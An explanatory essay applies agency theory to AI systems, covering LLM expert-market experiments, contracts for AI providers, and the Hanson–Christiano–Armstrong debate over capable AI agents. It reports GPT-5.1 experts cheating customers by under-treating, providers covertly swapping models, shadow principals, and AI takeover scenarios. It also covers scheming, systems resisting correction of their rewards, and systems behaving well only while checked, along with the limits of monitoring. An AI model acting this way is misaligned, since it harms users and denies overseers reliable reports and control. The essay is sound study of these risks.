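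The verifiability markets show most clearly that consumers overlooked how prices affect experts' incentives. Consumers bought from experts who charged 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one. Those prices give markups of 2 and 1, so the expert earns more by always giving the minor treatment, which makes a purchase worth only 5 − 4 = 1. Consumers refused to buy from experts who charged 5 and 9, although those prices give equal markups and a purchase would be worth 3 on average if the expert were honest.

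The consumers' refusal was more sensible than it seems. The theory simply assumes that an expert with equal markups will be honest, but the experts who charged 5 and 9 were instructed to maximise their own payoff and cheated widely despite their equal markups. The consumers' mistake was accepting the offer of 4 and 7.

Consumers would behave this way if they believed that experts choose treatments and prices at random. The expert would then solve the problem three-quarters of the time, so the expected payoff from buying would be 7.5 minus the average of the two prices, and the consumer should buy if that average is below 5.9. This rule matches what consumers did at the average prices in all eight markets without liability. It is an example of the level-1 reasoning described earlier, which treats the other side as unthinking. A dislike of high prices would fit the results equally well, but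 under either explanation the consumer doesn't consider how the prices affect the expert's incentives.

GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions correctly, so these consumers understood the rules but didn't work out what the rules implied for the expert. People made similar mistakes in the experiments on naive inference described earlier. The experts were closer to the rational agent once they had a customer. Those given no objective, or told to maximise their own payoff, consistently planned to cheat where the rules allowed it. But their pricing wasn't rational, since they charged too much to attract anyone when no rule constrained them.

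### Repeated markets and human markets

When the same players met for 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most consumers began to buy, but the experts kept cheating. With no rule, self-interested experts under-treated every big problem and charged about 4. Consumers therefore earned about 1 on average from a purchase, less than the 1.6 from staying out, yet most kept buying.

Letting consumers recognise individual experts, so that experts could build reputations, had mixed effects. When experts were self-interested, total consumer income was 160 without reputations and 55 with them. But prices differed by less than 0.2, and experts under-treated every big problem in both cases, so the income gap is probably due mainly to how many consumers happened to have small problems. The price and cheating figures are therefore better evidence of the effect of reputations than the income figures.

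Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran the same kind of market with people in 2011. The table uses Erlei and Meub's comparison of 16-round markets without reputations.

| | People | GPT-5.1, no objective | GPT-5.1, told to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big problems under-treated, no rule | 73% | 100% | 2% |
| Big problems under-treated, verifiability | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Average price paid, no rule | 5.35 | 4.66 | 4.37 |
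| Average price paid, verifiability | 5.19 | 2.70 | 5.80 |
| Customers per active expert, no rule | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

People cheated often but not always, and verifiability made them more honest. When given no objective, GPT-5.1 always under-treated, regardless of verifiability. Its consumers tended to choose the cheapest expert, which pushed prices down but gave experts no reason to treat them properly.

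Adding one sentence about fairness to the experts' instructions almost eliminated under-treatment. The experts' aims therefore depended far more on their instructions than on the market's rules, whereas a contract designer normally takes the agent's aims as given and changes the rules. A consumer who can't see the expert's instructions faces another kind of hidden information. These results come from a single model released in November 2025, and its prompt included the instruction to "find a strategy to play this game", which may have encouraged the default experts to cheat.

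### Who responds to the pay

Promising a language model a reward may not make it work harder. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 tasks with checkable answers, in 240 runs. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more computing resources raised their success rate on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

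This is consistent with Malenfant's results. In the team game, the payoffs determined which of two easy actions was better. In Su's tasks, the models may already have been trying to find the right answer, and promising a reward doesn't give them the computing power they lacked.

The company that runs a model, the provider, responds to money. When someone buys an AI service, the provider is the agent and the model is its equipment. The buyer sees the answer but not which model produced it or how many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) the provider spent on it. A provider on a flat fee saves money by using a cheaper model or cutting its reasoning short. A provider who charges by the token earns more by using more tokens than the answer needs.

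### Paying for accuracy

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, designed a contract for a provider who secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The buyer observes only the quality of the answers, measured as the percentage that are correct, and pays the provider a share α of their value. In this model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, but ever more slowly:

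accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs c, the provider adds tokens until the next one earns no more than it costs, which happens at:

x = (1/k) × ln(αMk/c)

The model also uses a fixed number of start-up tokens before it produces any correct answers. A larger share leads the provider to use more tokens and, at some point, makes a better but more expensive model worthwhile.

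Sreenivas and Larson estimated these curves for several pairs of models. One pair consisted of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on a set of mathematics problems. The small model can reach an accuracy of 50 per cent and the large one 82 per cent. Suppose each percentage point is worth 1 to the buyer, and a token costs 0.005 on the small model and 0.02 on the large one. The provider then switches to the large model at a share of about 0.37. The fitted curves imply these results:

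| | Model used | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Buyer's gain | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 0.14 | Small | 509 | 43% | 37.2 | 3.4 |
| Share of 0.37 | Large | 592 | 70% | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| Nothing hidden | Large | 804 | 78% | 61.7 | 0 |

If the provider uses the small model, the buyer's best offer is a share of 0.14. The buyer does better by offering just enough for the provider to switch models. A buyer who misjudges the provider's costs could lose a lot by offering slightly less than that, because accuracy would drop from 70 to 47 per cent.

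The agency cost is 61.7 − 44.6 = 17.1. The provider keeps 14.0 of this as rent, and the remaining 3.1 is lost because the provider uses too few tokens. If the buyer could verify the model but not the tokens, a share of only 0.23 would be enough, and the buyer would gain 49.0. Proof of which model the provider used would therefore be worth 4.4 to the buyer.

The contract makes the better model the provider's most profitable choice, provided both sides know the curves and costs and the buyer can check the answers. Checking answers is easy for mathematics problems with an answer key and much harder for legal advice. The contract does not guarantee a minimum quality.

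Sreenivas and Larson also tested parties who had to learn. A standard learning algorithm in the provider's role switched models at a share of 0.41 instead of 0.37. They then gave the role to three language models, along with the costs, the objective and their last 20 decisions. All three chose the large model more often as the share rose, but less sharply than the theory predicts, and they used too few tokens. They behaved like a bounded party that is still learning the odds, since they had the right objective but not the curves. Nothing in these results suggests they were pursuing another aim.

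### Clients who can leave at any time

Many AI services have no fixed end date, which can make an otherwise workable contract fail. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study a provider who promises a good model but may secretly substitute a cheaper one. The client observes the quality of each result and can leave after any task.

Suppose the client pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider then collects one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower expected cost per success. On a software benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 per cent of tasks at a cost of 27.03, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 per cent at a cost of 8.05. The cost per success is about 44 for Opus and 16 for Sonnet, so the provider would prefer Sonnet for this client however large the payment per success. The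 theory assumes that the client wants the better model, but if failed attempts do the client little harm, the substitution might even be efficient.

Another possible contract pays the provider only if every task succeeds. It fails completely if the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid.

A smaller example from the paper shows how the timing of the client's departure matters. The good model succeeds with probability 3/4 and costs 1 per task, while the cheap one succeeds with probability 1/4 and costs nothing. The client stays for at most two tasks. An all-success contract pays the provider only if every task succeeds, 2 for one task and 4 for two. If the client always leaves after one task, or always stays for two, the provider earns the same on average from either model. But if the client leaves after a success and otherwise tries again, the provider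 earns an average of 0.25 with the good model and 0.5 with the cheap one.

Velasevic and colleagues looked for the contract with the smallest maximum payment that makes the good model at least as profitable as the cheap one under every exit rule. This contract pays a fixed amount if the record of results is at least as likely under the good model as under the cheap one. In the example, it pays 4 if the client leaves with at least as many successes as failures.

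| When the client leaves | All-success contract: good model | All-success contract: cheap model | New contract: good model | New contract: cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| After two tasks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| After a success, or after two tasks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| After a failure, or after two tasks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The cheap model is never more profitable under the new contract, but a client who stays for two tasks pays an honest provider 3.75 on average, compared with 2.25 under the all-success contract.

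In general, the fixed payment must be at least:

(extra expected cost of the good model) / (difference between the two models' records)

for whichever exit rule makes this ratio largest. The difference is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the results distinguish the models. In the example it is one half under every exit rule, and the extra cost is highest, at 2, when the client always stays for two tasks. The payment must therefore be 4.

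### What an honest provider can count on

An honest provider can go unpaid through bad luck. In the example, a client who leaves after one failure pays nothing, even though the good model also fails a quarter of the time. A more lenient contract would withhold payment only if the record were more than 20 times as likely under the cheap model as under the good one. An honest provider would then have at most a 5 per cent chance of going unpaid, no matter when the client left.

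This leniency weakens the incentive, so the payment has to be larger, and with a short record the contract may not work. After two tasks, the worst possible record is only nine times as likely under the cheap model as under the good one. The lenient contract would therefore always pay, and the provider would have no reason to use the good model.

The client may not know how either model behaves. Velasevic and colleagues suggest a running score that needs only a promised level of service. It starts at 1, and after each task the client multiplies it by:

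1 + λ(promised success rate − result)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts to each result. If the provider promises a success rate of 75 per cent and λ is 8/3, each success divides the score by 3 and each failure multiplies it by 3. The client withholds payment if the final score is above 20. A provider who keeps the promise goes unpaid at most 5 per cent of the time.

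This protects an honest provider even if the client knows nothing about the models. But to deter a dishonest one, the client needs to know what the cheaper model costs and how often it succeeds, because the payment has to outweigh what the provider would save by cheating.

The contract also targets only one substitute model. In a test with figures for Anthropic's models, a contract designed to stop a provider from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard. But Velasevic and colleagues constructed hypothetical cases in which a provider would gain by using a model the contract wasn't designed for, so a client who hasn't thought of every available model can't rely on the contract.

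## Whether agency theory covers AI systems more capable than their principals

In the last section, the worst outcome for a client was a string of failed tasks. An AI system that understands a job far better than its principal might find actions the principal has never considered, and some of them could do much more damage. Since 2019, economists and AI safety researchers have debated whether agency theory gives any reason to expect the principal's losses to stay limited.

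### Hanson's challenge

The argument began with a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In its first part, AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints to the police, until the measures no longer match what people want. In the second part, some systems seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually can't regain control.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) treated this as a claim about agency. He thought it plausible that people who delegate twice as much lose about twice as much to agency problems, while their agents earn about twice as much rent. He read Christiano's scenario as requiring losses to grow so much faster than benefits that people end up worse off. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that.

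Economists have found that delegation gets harder when more is hidden, outcomes are noisier, the parties are impatient or risk-averse, the agent is hard to replace, or agents can coordinate. Hanson pointed out that they haven't found it gets harder when agents are cleverer. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, which is as clever as an agent can be, and agents' rents are still modest. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

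Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said human-level AI was at least a century away. That estimate looks much less plausible now, but his argument about agency doesn't depend on it.

### The replies

Christiano replied that economists would treat a gap in intelligence as a gap in information, because a principal who can't work something out is in much the same position as one who can't see it, so a more capable agent would make the problem worse. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause agency problems, such as what agents know about their own effort and ability, and that smarter agents don't obviously have much more of that kind of information.

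Hanson added that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent and do not produce huge rents. When a reader asked which ones, Hanson suggested search terms and linked to three papers, but the reader found that in all three the agent was at least as limited as the principal. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (2014), a review, fits this pattern. It describes research on contracts designed to exploit agents' mistakes, which principals may understand better than the agents do. A very capable AI agent would instead understand more than its principal.

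In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) took up the example of child monarchs. Richard III deposed Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists see milder failures because they study settings where strong institutions punish serious betrayal. He doubted that institutions would reliably detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems.

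These cases show that an agent can take everything, but they don't show that more capable agents are more likely to do so. Armstrong chose rulers whose advisers had betrayed them. As one commenter pointed out, it would be more useful to compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers. If the rates are similar, a wider gap in understanding may not make betrayal more likely.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature, consulted several economists, and found only two papers in which the principal was more limited than the agent. One was Zhao's model of unawareness, in which either party can overlook actions. Carlier and Davidson also warned that a small change in an agency model's assumptions can produce a completely different contract. Results about salespeople or executives may therefore not apply to AI systems.

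Carlier and Davidson also considered rents too narrow a measure. If an employee buys a gun with their wages and shoots their employer, the employer's loss isn't counted as a rent. Christiano told them that his scenario is similar, in that AI systems earn ordinary rents and later use the influence they have accumulated. Hanson told AI Impacts that this baffled him, because he had taken agency failure to be the whole point, and any large social change can redistribute wealth.

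The criticism of rents is right, but it only partly answers Hanson, who also counted the harm from getting less of what you want from an agent. For example, the risk-averse salesperson described earlier caused an agency cost of 1 but earned no rent.

Wei Dai, another participant, asked why hidden action should produce rents if agents compete for the work. Carlier and Davidson then softened their claim that AI systems would earn rents, saying instead that they could. One answer to Dai comes from the example of the salesperson with limited liability. No salesperson would make the effort for a bonus below 2.5, so competition can't remove the rent of 1. An AI system that owns nothing also has nothing to forfeit, so it could earn such a rent if it valued what it was paid.

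Carlier and Davidson doubted that new models of unaware principals would help much, because the results follow almost directly from what the economist assumes the agent can do. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand follow directly too, and economists still find them useful.

### The best case for Hanson

Carroll's theorem gives Hanson a stronger argument than the ones he used. The theorem's guarantee already allows for methods the principal doesn't know about, so an agent who thinks of more of them can't reduce it.

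Carroll doesn't discuss AI systems, but his formula also shows what happens when the agent becomes more productive. The first row of the table describes the distributor from the earlier example.

| Revenue from the known method | Cost of the known method | Surplus | Company's guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 64 | 16 | 48 | 16 |
| 64 | 4 | 60 | 36 |

In the second row, revenue, cost and the guarantee are each four times as large, which matches Hanson's rule of thumb. In the third row, the distributor produces four times the revenue at the original cost, and the guarantee is nine times as large.

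Losses are also limited when a principal buys from an agent with hidden costs. In the earlier procurement example, a principal who considers only a unit cost of 2 offers 16 for 8 units. If an AI system can make them for nothing, it keeps a rent of 16. The principal gains 32, the same as from an agent with a cost of 2, and so is no worse off than before the system existed. A principal who knew the true cost could have gained 50, which is 18 more. The loss can't be larger than 18 in this example, because the system's cost can't fall below zero.

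### Where the limit fails

Both arguments depend on limits to the harm an agent can do. In the procurement example, the principal receives a fixed quantity of goods. In Carroll's basic model, the amount the distributor brings in can't fall below zero.

If the earlier gamble, which brings in 24 one time in three, can also cause a loss, the company bears the whole loss but keeps only half of any revenue. The distributor earns as much from the gamble as from visiting shops, so slightly better odds would make the distributor switch. The table covers losses of different sizes.

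| Loss if the gamble fails | Distributor's average pay | Company's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | −2 |
| 90 | 4 | −56 |
| 900 | 4 | −596 |

The company's losses grow without limit while the distributor's pay stays the same, so a measure of rents would miss the danger completely.

A company that knew how bad the result could be would protect itself. If the largest possible loss is L, applying Carroll's formula to revenue above that level gives a best guarantee of:

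20 − 4√(16 + L)

This is zero when L is 9 and negative when L is larger, so a cautious company would then hire nobody. Hanson's limit therefore holds for a principal who knows how much can be lost and is free not to delegate, but not for one who wrongly thinks nothing can be lost.

This is only an inference from the theorem, which can't show whether capable AI systems would have such actions. A careless human distributor might also be able to lose 900. Capability matters if it gives the agent more ways to do damage or makes them harder to foresee, but agency models take the list of actions as given.

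Another of Carroll's conditions, that the agent has little to gain besides its pay, supports Armstrong's argument. A regent who can seize the throne does not meet this condition, and neither does any agent that can take the principal's assets without being punished.

Carlier and Davidson expected people to stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. But people would have to notice the problem in time and be able to bear the losses from stopping. Christiano argued that a child monarch is worse off when a neighboring king gets cleverer advisers, because the child then has to rely more on advisers too. Hanson asked for a model in which smarter agents leave both rivals worse off.

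Suppose two firms each earn 10 if neither uses an AI system. If only one uses it, that firm earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both use it, each earns 7. Each firm earns more by using the system whatever the other does, so both use it and earn 7 instead of 10. This example shows that Christiano's outcome is possible, not that it is likely. A firm's freedom to refuse may not protect it, since a firm that refuses earns 4 instead of 10 once its rival has delegated.

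### Reward functions as unfinished contracts

A designer can accidentally leave an AI system free to take a dangerous action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour, have gaps for many of the same reasons that contracts do. Designers can't think of everything, adding detail takes effort, and nobody knows how to express some aims in code. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to revise the rule later.

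Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention vases. The mover would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed for breaking it, and so treats the contract as if it included a term about vases.

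Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system needs to predict what the people around it would condemn, and to count that against an action. They don't think designers can solve the problem by listing every norm, because the boxes might contain urgently needed medical supplies, or the vase might be sacred.

An AI system can predict what people want without giving it much weight in its decisions. In Erlei and Meub's market, GPT-5.1 could apparently recognize fair treatment, but fairness had little effect on its choices until the instructions mentioned it.

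Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider systems that might resist changes to their reward functions, though they call this part more speculative. They draw one idea from Spence's signalling model. If a badly aligned system loses more from human correction than a well-aligned one does, a system's willingness to ask for human input could indicate whether it is well aligned.

Suppose correction lowers a well-aligned system's payoff by 1 and a badly aligned system's by 5, and the designer gives wider powers to any system that asks for human input. If those powers raise either system's payoff by 3, only the well-aligned one asks. But a more capable system could probably do more with them. If they raised the badly aligned system's payoff by 6, it would ask too, and the designer could no longer tell the two apart by whether they ask.

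### Pay, monitoring and penalties

A principal who has foreseen the danger still needs a way to influence the agent. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual methods may not work on AI systems. Bonuses and penalties depend on self-interest, and an AI system doesn't necessarily care about money. A designer could make it care, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to resolve.

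Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents do harm when they are disloyal, but AI systems often do harm because they aren't competent at an unfamiliar task. Su's experiment, in which extra computing power helped and promised rewards didn't, fits this view. Malenfant's results fit it less well, because incompetence wasn't why Fable 5 failed to maximise its payoff. Incompetence is also likely to explain less of the harm as systems become more capable.

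Monitoring AI systems is difficult because they can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and because some of their work, such as running a business, is hard to judge. Kolt calls using other AI systems to monitor them promising but potentially perilous, since the monitors can fail in the same ways.

This gives Hanson's critics an argument he should accept. His list of things that make delegation harder includes hidden actions, though not intelligence. If more capable systems are harder to monitor, agency problems should get worse because more actions are hidden, even if intelligence does no harm in itself.

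Penalties, like bonuses, don't work if the system is indifferent to them. Liability can still influence the company that built or deployed the system, because the company wants to avoid losing money. But the company then faces the same problem, since it may not know what its system will do either.

### Systems with more than one principal

The company that develops an AI system can also be a source of conflict. Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that the system may serve "shadow principals", such as its developer or advertisers, while its user believes that they alone control it.

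Suppose a travel assistant can book a hotel worth 50 to the user or one worth 40, and the second hotel pays the assistant's provider a commission of 15. If the provider has designed the assistant to maximise the user's benefit plus the commission, it books the second hotel, and the user loses 10. The user could compare prices or switch to another assistant, but has no reason to if the possibility of a commission has never occurred to them.

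Search engines and social media already have this conflict, so it doesn't require an especially capable system. But Stocker and Lehr point out that the better an assistant serves its users, the more they trust and depend on it, and the more harm it can do if it acts against their interests. They therefore want ways to measure whose interests a system serves.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies agency theory to people who delegate to AI systems and to AI systems that delegate to one another. Its main case is scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper argues that economists who study mechanism design had already defined what AI researchers now call "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion".

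Agency theory applies to AI systems more capable than their principals, but it doesn't supply a contract that solves the problem. A system that behaves well whenever anyone checks, but plans to misbehave once the checks stop, has the same record as an honest system. By the informativeness principle, pay based on that record can't discourage the plan, however long the record is. The principal needs other evidence, such as a test that the system doesn't recognise as one, and a more capable system is likely to be harder to fool.
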